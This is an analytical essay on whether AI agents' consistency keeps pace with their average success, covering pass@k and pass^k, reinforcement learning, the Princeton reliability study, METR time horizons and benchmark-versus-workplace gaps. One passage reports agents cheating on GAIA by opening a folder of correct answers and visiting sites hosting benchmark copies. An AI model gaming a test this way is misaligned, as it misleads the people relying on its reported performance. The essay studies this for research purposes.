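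Some success rates rose more than 200-fold. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of competitive programming problems to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on one set of mathematics problems, but any correct final answer counted, including a lucky guess. Guessing rarely works on the programming problems, and the Pythia models solved none of them in 10,000 attempts.

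These curves are upper limits on what a user would get, because common ways of picking out a correct attempt without an automatic checker stopped improving after about 100 attempts. The automatic tests were also sometimes wrong. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on the next, though the overall results were similar without those problems. For 35 of the 122 programming contest problems that Brown and colleagues could check, the tests rejected some correct solutions.

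The τ-bench study of customer service, from the same year, looked at the opposite problem of succeeding every time. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but succeeded eight times in a row only about 25% of the time. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard, that second figure would have been 2%. GPT-4o succeeded on only 35% of single attempts at the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that τ-bench's tasks take only minutes, and that the original study did not test whether longer tasks make success harder to repeat.

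Average success on the airline tasks has risen since then. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 but only 30% for GPT-5 in the same agent software. These averages don't show how often the models could repeat a success on the same task.

The best current models seem to lose less of their score than earlier models when they have to succeed on every attempt. GPT-4o kept about two fifths of its single-attempt score over eight attempts on the shop's tasks, while Claude Opus 5 kept about seven tenths over 20 attempts on Thinkingbox. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. We would need results from many models on the same tasks to tell whether consistency has improved as fast as average success.

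### What reinforcement learning does to the curves

One likely reason for the change is reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. A model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. This could raise pass@1 by making the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, or by enabling it to solve new ones. If training mostly turns occasional successes into regular ones, the delay between one-success and every-time tasks should be short, because reliable performance would soon follow the first successes.

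*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two effects with pass@k. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using the same prompts and settings. If the training enabled a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still be ahead of the original after hundreds of attempts, but if it only made known solutions more frequent, the original should catch up.

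The original models caught up, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook the trained ones. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% as training went on, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. Success rates on individual problems moved toward 100%, but more problems ended up at zero.

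Mathematics benchmarks often check only the final answer, so lucky guesses could explain the original models' good results. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it had solved, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

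Another possible explanation was that trained models tend to give similar answers each time. Raising the temperature to restore variety helped a little, but the trained models still fell behind after many attempts. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model, however, raised its whole pass@k curve. So small models can learn more than they did from this kind of practice.

How the training works explains much of this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when every attempt at a problem fails, the training has nothing to reinforce. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in their controlled comparisons. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time. At 50%, almost every set of eight contains both successes and failures, and the model can learn from the contrast.

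The same arithmetic applies when a model is almost always right. GRPO, the method behind most of the trained models in the study, compares eight attempts at the same problem, so it provides no training signal when all eight succeed. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, less than 1% of these batches will contain a failure. Training therefore has the strongest effect on tasks with middling success rates, and a weak one when a model is already reliable but an every-time task requires it to be more so. Developers can compensate with more attempts or harder versions of a task, but both take extra resources.

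Li and colleagues applied this when they trained Qwen3.8-27B on business tasks, selecting 187 tasks on which the model probably succeeded between 8% and 90% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu found that this training raised the model's average and its pass^20 but hardly changed its pass@20.

Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning is limited to what a model can already do. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of problems. They reported that it beat the original across many values of k, and that it solved some problems the original did not solve at any number of attempts they tested. In the 2026 work on curricula, the researchers agree with Yue and colleagues about standard training, but argue that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its earlier limit. The main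 disagreement is over whether training can produce a first success on problems the original model never solves.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result, and they suggested that agents learning over many steps in an interactive environment might discover new methods. The models they studied had at most 32 billion parameters, so the study is weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can learn.

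The Thinkingbox results hint at the same pattern, however. GPT-6 Astra solved 360 tasks at least once, compared with 453 for the far smaller Qwen3.8-27B, but the number it solved on every attempt was six times Qwen's. Heavy reinforcement learning could produce this result, but it could also arise if Astra consistently interpreted a rule differently from the benchmark. OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to tell.

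If training turns occasional success into regular success, that supports the weak claim, which predicts a short delay. Once a model can do a task one time in five, developers would just need to build a checker and let the model practice. The checker only has to work in training. A shop can't tell at once whether a real refund was right, but Li and colleagues could check thousands of simulated refunds against a database whose correct final state they knew. The strong claim would then apply mainly to tasks that developers can't simulate well, and to tasks that need much higher reliability than this training has yet delivered, since Qwen3.8-27B still failed about two attempts in five afterward.

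Such training could even hurt the mathematician searching for a proof. If her lemma is among the problems whose success rate drops from 1% to zero, the trained model will fail in all of a thousand attempts, where the older model would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. She could keep both models and divide her attempts between them. The trained model is better for the shop, which needs the same result each time.

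## Is consistency improving more slowly than average success?

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that it is, after testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They found that average success rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. However, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score on their consistency measure, so the score can stay flat while agents get much better at repeating their successes. Measured by pass^k, most of the newest models are more consistent than earlier ones.

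### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, running every task five times. The oldest model was Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 questions. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, from which they kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

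Following the safety-critical industries it surveyed, the study divides reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and cost about the same.
- Robustness is how much of an agent's success survives a change in conditions. The researchers injected faults such as timeouts into a fifth of tool calls, changed the format of dates and field names, and had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions with typos and abbreviations, as a hurried person might type them.
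- Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as the limit on a refund, and how much harm results. GPT-4o judged this from a record of each run.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety has its own score, because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

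On τ-bench, reliability improved moderately. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model an average success rate of 20.5% and a reliability score of 0.70 out of 1. GPT-5.5, released two years later, reached 79.5% and 0.89, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. On GAIA, average success rose nearly as much, from 12.9% to 62.8%, but reliability rose only from 0.69 to 0.79. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

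Progress also varied between dimensions. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they are no better at telling which answers are wrong, an ability a shop would need to send doubtful cases to a clerk. They break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation. Most models cope well with timeouts and changed formats, but some still do noticeably worse when someone rephrases the request.

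Consistency changed little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task.

### A consistency score that rewards constant failure

The study's outcome-consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

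This formula counts success and failure equally. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every task and an agent with a 90% chance both have a true score of 0.64, but the first almost never succeeds five times in a row, while the second does so 59% of the time.

The score even falls when an agent starts to solve a task it always failed before. That task's score drops from 1 toward 0 as the success rate approaches 50%, and returns to 1 only when success becomes certain. Suppose an old agent always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight. A new agent always solves six, solves two half the time and never solves the last two. The overall score falls from 1 to 0.8, even though pass^5 triples from 20% to 61%.

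This happens in the real data. The average of (2p − 1)² depends only on the average success rate and pass^2, so pass^2 can be worked out from the two published numbers. With five runs per task, it is the average success rate minus 5/16 of the gap between the score and 1. Applied to the figures on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, this gives:

| Agent | Average success | Outcome-consistency score | Two successes in a row (pass^2) | Chance of repeating a success |
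|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% | 80% |
| The most accurate agent | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% | 94% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the same consistency score as the most accurate agent, even though Haiku is consistently wrong and the other agent is consistently right. A shop that wants two correct refunds in a row would see a ninefold improvement from Haiku to the most accurate agent, even though the score is unchanged.

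The chance of repeating a success depends partly on average success. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from differences between tasks, is therefore a fairer comparison. On GAIA, it is between 0.70 and 0.77 for the four most accurate agents and between 0.41 and 0.71 for the other eleven. The most accurate agents thus seem somewhat more consistent than the rest, even after allowing for their higher averages.

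GPT-5.5 is an exception, at 0.46. It succeeds eight percentage points more often than the next most accurate agent, but its pass^2 is only about three points higher. So some models, including a recent one, do have the problem that Rabanser and colleagues describe.

Other benchmarks show the same flaw in measures of consistency that ignore whether the agent succeeds. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild electronic circuits from experiments on their pins, ran each task twice and compared the results. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max looked consistent only because each model's two attempts scored close to zero.

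The finding about smaller models may have a similar cause, since a small model scores as more consistent if it fails more tasks on every attempt. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), by contrast, suggests that the best models are more consistent than smaller ones. It ran each model five times on 467 tasks, each a long chain of dependent calls to other software. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate fell by 26 points when it had to succeed all five times, and GPT-5-mini's fell by 15. The best models' rates fell by only two to four points.

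### Other reasons for caution

The overall reliability score is an even weaker measure of repeated success. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the score, because it is one of three equally weighted parts of the consistency dimension, which is itself a third of the total. Robustness makes up another third, and it had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum on two of its three tests.

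Differences in temperature may also hide some progress. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, but users can't change it for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these ran at their default settings. All six reasoning models in the study date from December 2024 or later, so the newer models may have had a source of variation that the older ones lacked.

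The evidence is also narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. They used two benchmarks and one agent program for each. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a change in one can move the outcome-consistency score by almost 0.04.

An early version of the study, covering 14 models, also contained a mistake in the consistency formula. It divided one estimate of variance by another that was too small for the comparison, so any task with mixed results scored zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about that version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The corrected GAIA scores run from 58% to 84%. The correction makes agents look more consistent in general, but Rabanser and colleagues say that consistency is still improving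 slowly.

They also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a folder the agents could open, and some agents went to websites that host copies of the benchmark. A missing piece of software also made every task with an Excel spreadsheet fail, and failing every time would have counted as perfect consistency. The final version fixes these problems.

### How the researchers answer their critics

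Rabanser and colleagues designed the measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. They argue that accuracy is about how often an agent fails and reliability is about what its failures are like. The score is meant to reward agents that fail predictably, which is a reasonable goal for someone deciding how to supervise an agent. But the score doesn't measure how often agents succeed on every attempt, which a forecaster needs to know to predict when they can do every-time tasks.

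They consider the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy, which current models are far from. Below that level, two models with the same average accuracy can behave very differently, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 did on Thinkingbox.

Another objection is that consistency is sometimes undesirable. They agree that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and that training an agent to be consistent could stop it from discovering better methods. They reply that users can leave out unwanted dimensions.

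The essay also gives reasons its conclusions could be wrong. The choice of measures is partly subjective, though the researchers settled on the list before running the experiments so that their expectations would not influence it. Reliability could also be improving more slowly than accuracy while still improving fast. If the measured trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years, though the researchers don't expect this to happen.

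### Does consistency fall on longer tasks?

Reliability could also lag if agents become more erratic as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* tested this with 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two agent programs, producing 23,392 completed runs.

With the simpler program, average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52% on tasks that take two hours or more. The drop depended heavily on the type of work. On a scale that gives partial credit, the score for programming fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while the score for document processing hardly changed. This is because some documents that take a person an hour to read need only a few steps from an agent.

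The study claims that the best models become more variable on long tasks, and that this is a sign of ability. For the four strongest models, the variance in success rates between tasks was about 2.4 to 2.6 times as high for long work as for short work. For the rest, it was at most 1.3 times as high. Weak models fail at nearly all long tasks, so their results have little room to vary.

But this pattern follows almost entirely from the averages. The variance of a yes-or-no result with average m is m(1 − m), which is largest when m is 50%. GLM-4.5 Air averaged 90.7% on shorter tasks and 72.7% on longer ones, so the formula gives a variance ratio of 2.35. The study measured 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26. The ratio therefore adds very little information about consistency beyond the average success rates.

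The study also reports that rankings by "capability" and "reliability" differ, but reliability here means average success on the longest tasks, not pass^k. GLM-4.5 Air came first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. This can help in choosing a model, but it doesn't show that the model's results became harder to repeat.

There is also no good evidence that success falls faster with length than independent errors would predict. *Beyond pass@1* treats a long task as equivalent to four short ones and points out that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, when its success rate on short ones implied 33%. But by the same rule, eight of the ten models did better than predicted. The study is good evidence that longer work is harder, but it doesn't follow models over time, so it can't show that consistency is improving more slowly than average success.

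### What the newest models show

Better evidence comes from benchmarks that run older and newer models on the same tasks many times. On Thinkingbox, the business tasks from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 32% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 on 67%. The number of tasks solved in all 20 attempts rose by a larger factor, from 70 to 241.

A consistency score that treats 20 failures the same as 20 successes would not reflect most of this improvement. Opus 4.6 got the same result in all 20 attempts on 58% of tasks, and Opus 5 did so on 68%. That gain is modest, but Opus 5 can solve many of the tasks that Opus 4.6 always failed.

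OpenAI's models went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra with less change in average success, so they provide a cleaner test. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work with eight runs per task, is the clearest counterexample to the general improvement:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox (20 runs) | Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 5 | 56% → 79% | 14% → 48% |
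| Thinkingbox (20 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 87% → 71% | 16% → 46% |
| *DMAIC-Bench* (3 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 44% → 42% | 29% → 35% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* (8 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 64% → 76% | 18% → 13% |

Astra was more consistent than its predecessor on business tasks and slightly more consistent on analytical ones, though the second result is weak because it amounts to 17 tasks solved every time instead of 14. On the auditing tasks, both models averaged 44%, but Astra solved more of them at least once and fewer of them every time. Consistency seems to depend heavily on the kind of work.

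Models released by different companies at around the same time also differ in consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), agents attempted each task, a change to unfamiliar software, five times. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on every attempt for 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent on individual tasks, but its total score barely changed between runs because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. A steady total score is therefore not evidence that an agent will repeat its success on a given task.

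Average success is still a good guide to which models can succeed every time. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which tests programming in a game engine, found that ranking models by single attempts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by five successes in a row (correlation 0.90). But success rates were about 31 percentage points lower for solving a task in all five attempts than for solving it at least once in five. Claude Fable 5 scored 49% on the first measure and 80% on the second. Improving average success seems to bring most of the progress on pass^k, but a large gap remains for every-time tasks.

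### If each nine is equally hard

Rabanser and colleagues think that high-stakes unsupervised work needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach those rates. They expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the one before, as Karpathy does with his "march of nines". They don't test this expectation in the essay.

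If each tenfold cut in the failure rate took the same time T, the failure rate would fall exponentially. An agent that now succeeds 90% of the time would reach 99.9% after 2T and 99.999% after 4T. If T were six months, these would take one year and two years, which fits the weak claim of a short delay. If T were two years, they would take four years and eight years, which fits the strong claim. The pace Karpathy reported at Tesla implies a T of roughly 20 to 30 months.

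If the failure rate starts at 10% and falls tenfold at regular intervals, progress looks like stagnation on an ordinary chart. The first cut adds nine percentage points to the success rate, the next adds 0.9 and the one after that adds 0.09. So a success rate that flattens near 100% is compatible with failures becoming rarer as fast as ever. The delay between reaching one level of reliability and a higher one would also stay constant, rather than shrink as models improve. METR's view that its trends for 50% and 80% success run in parallel implies a similarly stable delay between those lower levels.

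Even if each nine of reliability is equally hard to reach, the pace may not be steady. If developers put more money and computing power into reliability each year, or AI does more of the research, later nines could arrive faster than earlier ones. Later nines could also be harder to reach than Rabanser and colleagues expect, because a reliable agent produces few failures to learn from.

The study's data give only a rough idea of T. On τ-bench, the failure rate fell from 79.5% with Claude 3 Haiku to 20.5% with GPT-5.5 in 25 months. At that pace, a tenfold cut takes about three and a half years. But Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, and raising success from 20% to 80% may be a different kind of problem from raising it from 90% to 99% and then 99.9%.

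Errors in current benchmarks would make very high reliability hard to detect. Almost half of the original airline tasks in τ-bench had errors, and if 1% of a benchmark's tasks have wrong reference answers, a perfect agent will score only 99%.

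## How much later does reliable performance arrive?

At the recent pace of progress, AI would reach 99% success on software tasks of a given length roughly two years after reaching 50%. At the slower average pace of 2019 to 2025, the wait would be closer to four years. Both figures are extrapolated from time horizons, which nobody has measured at 99% success. Data from real work suggest a longer delay there.

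### How METR measures a time horizon

METR finds out how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to try, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

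The first of these models is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. A post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collects METR's figures for the other two:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

The ratio implies a delay. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it has to double twice to reach the 50% horizon's current length. That takes 14 months if horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025. This calculation holds only if both horizons grow at the same speed, which they seem to do. METR originally estimated doubling times of 212 days at 50% success and 213 days at 80%.

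Horizons are now growing faster. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace, two doublings take about seven months.

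A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work without supervision. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a day of refunds is a very short task done many times. The shop therefore needs an AI whose horizon at 99% or 99.9% success is a few minutes, rather than one with a long horizon at 50%.

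### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Short tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. Small choices in the analysis and a few broken tasks would also affect the result much more. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other.

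Even the 50% horizons of recent models are uncertain, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its January 2026 task set, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

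The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This error would barely affect the delay between 50% and 99%, because it would shift both horizons by the same factor. Random errors are a bigger problem because if some tasks are harder or easier than their listed times suggest, the fitted curve will be too flat and the delay will look longer than it is.

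### The half-life model

To estimate the delay at 99%, we need to know how success falls with task length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple answer in the Forethought essay on half-lives. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life. On a task of length t:

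success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon at a success rate of p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times h, the 50% horizon. At 80%, the multiplier is 0.32, or about a third. At 99%, it is 0.0145, or 1/69. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so it would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 51 seconds.

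A 69-fold increase takes about 6.1 doublings. The 99% horizon would therefore reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and 43 months after if each takes seven. Each further nine of reliability requires another tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings, which takes 12 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. The 23-month figure happens to be close to the time Karpathy's team at Tesla took to add each nine.

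Ord found that the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number rather than two. However, he compared the fits by eye and called for a formal test. The model predicts a smaller gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than METR measured for any of the three AI models above. For GPT-5, it would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate is 25 minutes.

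Human performance doesn't fit the model well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model implies a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Another is that the data combine people of different abilities. The weaker ones fail early, and the stronger ones keep the average up on long tasks.

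### METR's curve gives a similar delay

METR's logistic curve is easiest to understand through odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 80% success the odds are 4, and at 50% they are 1. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the odds fall from 4 to 1 over two doublings of task length, so they halve with each doubling. The odds are then simply h/t, which means that:

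success rate = h/(h + t)

A 99% success rate means odds of 99, so the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon. That is 6.6 doublings behind, compared with 6.1 in Ord's model. The two curves give similar delays all the way up:

| Success rate | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 to 2.0 | 6 to 7 months | 11 to 14 months |
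| 95% | 3.8 to 4.2 | 14 to 15 months | 26 to 30 months |
| 99% | 6.1 to 6.6 | 22 to 24 months | 43 to 46 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 to 10.0 | 34 to 36 months | 66 to 70 months |
| 99.999% | 16.1 to 16.6 | 58 to 60 months | 113 to 116 months |

The lower figure in each range comes from Ord's model and the higher from METR's curve. The narrowness of the ranges is little reason to trust them, since neither curve has been tested near 99%. The ranges also depend on the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. With GPT-5's ratio of 5.5, METR's curve puts the 99% horizon 8.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which adds about five months to the delay at the faster pace.

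The pace could also change, and every delay in the table would shrink if doublings got faster. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, the delay at 99% would be about 17 months rather than 22. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR recently found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up.

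### How far ahead are one-success tasks?

The delay so far is measured from 50% success to 99%, but someone searching for a proof doesn't need a 50% success rate. If 1% is enough, AI becomes useful to her even earlier, though the two curves differ sharply on how much earlier. In Ord's model, the 1% horizon is 6.6 times the 50% horizon, or 2.7 doublings ahead. On METR's curve, it is 99 times as long, or 6.6 doublings ahead. At 3.6 months per doubling, 1% success on a given task arrives ten months before 50% success in Ord's model and two years before it on METR's curve.

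The longer lead is mostly not real, because a 1% average success rate across many tasks does not mean a 1% chance of success on each task. In METR's runs, GPT-5 succeeded either every time or never on many of the tasks.

METR's curve can arise from Ord's model if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate per minute, and these rates follow an exponential distribution, with many low rates and a few very high ones. Averaging Ord's formula over all the tasks then gives exactly h/(h + t). On tasks 99 times as long as the 50% horizon, the average success rate is 1%, but most of the successes come from a few easy tasks. A thousand attempts at each task would therefore solve only about 7% of the tasks, whereas they would solve nearly all of them if every task had a 1% chance of success.

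It makes more sense to ask how long a task can be if the user wants a 50% chance of at least one success:

| Attempts | Longest task, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Lead at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 10 | About 4 | About 7 months |
| 1,000 | About 10.5 | About 12 months |

The answers are nearly the same whether or not difficulty varies in this way. Ten attempts provide more than half the benefit of a thousand.

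Adding this lead to the delay at 99% suggests that a user who can make a thousand attempts and recognise a success could use AI for tasks of a given length about three years before a user who needs 99% reliability. If horizons doubled every seven months, the difference would be nearly six years. Ord's model and METR's curve give estimates within a few months of each other. If the attempts tend to fail together, or if difficulty varies even more than the exponential distribution implies, the thousand attempts will bring less than a year's lead.

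This supports a version of the weak claim for tasks where 95% or 99% reliability is enough, since a delay of two or three years is short compared with that of self-driving cars. It's less encouraging for tasks that require 99.999%, where the total delay would be nearly six years even at the current pace and more than ten at the older pace.

### Short tasks outside software

These calculations use METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have clear rules for success, and are mostly about software, machine learning and security. If the curves applied to customer service, GPT-5 would succeed on 94% to 98% of tasks that take a person five minutes. But GPT-5.5, a later model, succeeded on 79.5% of τ-bench's airline tasks in the Princeton study, although those tasks take only minutes and the researchers had removed the ones with known errors.

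The horizon for one kind of work is therefore weak evidence about reliability in another. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. In its follow-up work, trends in other fields were also exponential but started from different levels. If customer service starts from a much lower level, the delay for refunds would be the delay between 50% and 99% plus the delay between software tests and customer service.

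### What OpenAI's researchers see

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence on the second gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff hand to them, without anyone stepping in:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These success rates are much lower than METR's tests would suggest. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the middle of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. A model that can finish a week's work in METR's tests has a horizon roughly 18 times as long as the October figure.

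On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents had a doubling time of about five months. Progress at 80% is much less clear. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but these figures are extrapolations, because OpenAI published no rates for tasks that short in these two bands. Changing October's 35% by two percentage points in either direction moves the 80% horizon to between about 10 and 24 minutes, so the data are compatible with no progress at 80% or with almost a doubling. If the 80% horizon did barely grow, that would be a worrying sign for every-time tasks, because it would suggest that reliability on short tasks hardly improved while longer tasks became much more feasible.

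The tasks also changed between March and October. The Rundown AI points out that some of the improvement could come from researchers learning what to delegate. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents got better, which would hide some of the progress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the time bands are based on estimates of human effort rather than measured times.

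Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A single horizon for "AI research" averages over differences like this. Monitoring did best even though it is an every-time task, where a missed problem can waste a great deal of computing time, while a user can often test code and try again. A 79% success rate is still far too low for people to stop checking the agents' work.

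Human help also makes reliability harder to judge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes an earlier OpenAI report in which more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band had needed at least one intervention. An agent that needs one correction in six hours is valuable to a researcher at her desk, but much less valuable to a business that wants to leave it running overnight. According to The Rundown AI, the charts in that report also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those tasks fail more often than others, the published success rates were too high.

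### Are the benchmark forecasts 33 times too high?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the difference between benchmarks and real work undermines the best-known AI forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that estimates of the 80%-success horizon based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

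Naam estimates the benchmark side of this comparison by converting a model's score on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into the horizon METR would be expected to find. For the internal side, he uses OpenAI's November report and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The 33-fold and 41-fold figures correctly compare each company's data with an estimate for the same model.

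Naam also gives much larger ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These compare the internal figures with the 80% horizon of the best model available on 1 September 2026, which he estimates at 26.7 hours. The ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is within the range of 10 to 24 minutes calculated above from the company's published success rates, so his reading of the OpenAI data looks reasonable. But his larger ratios combine the gap between tests and work with the gap between the best model and the ones people were using.

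A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, real work at OpenAI would stay 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam argues that internal horizons are growing much more slowly, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. If he is right, the delay is increasing. But four months is a short period for such a noisy measure, and the task mix was changing.

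Naam discusses three objections to his argument. The first is that ECI may be a poor way to estimate METR horizons. METR's own measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks, so this uncertainty is hard to remove. But the estimate would have to be off by five doublings to eliminate a 33-fold gap, and the rougher comparison at 50%, which doesn't use ECI, still shows an 18-fold gap.

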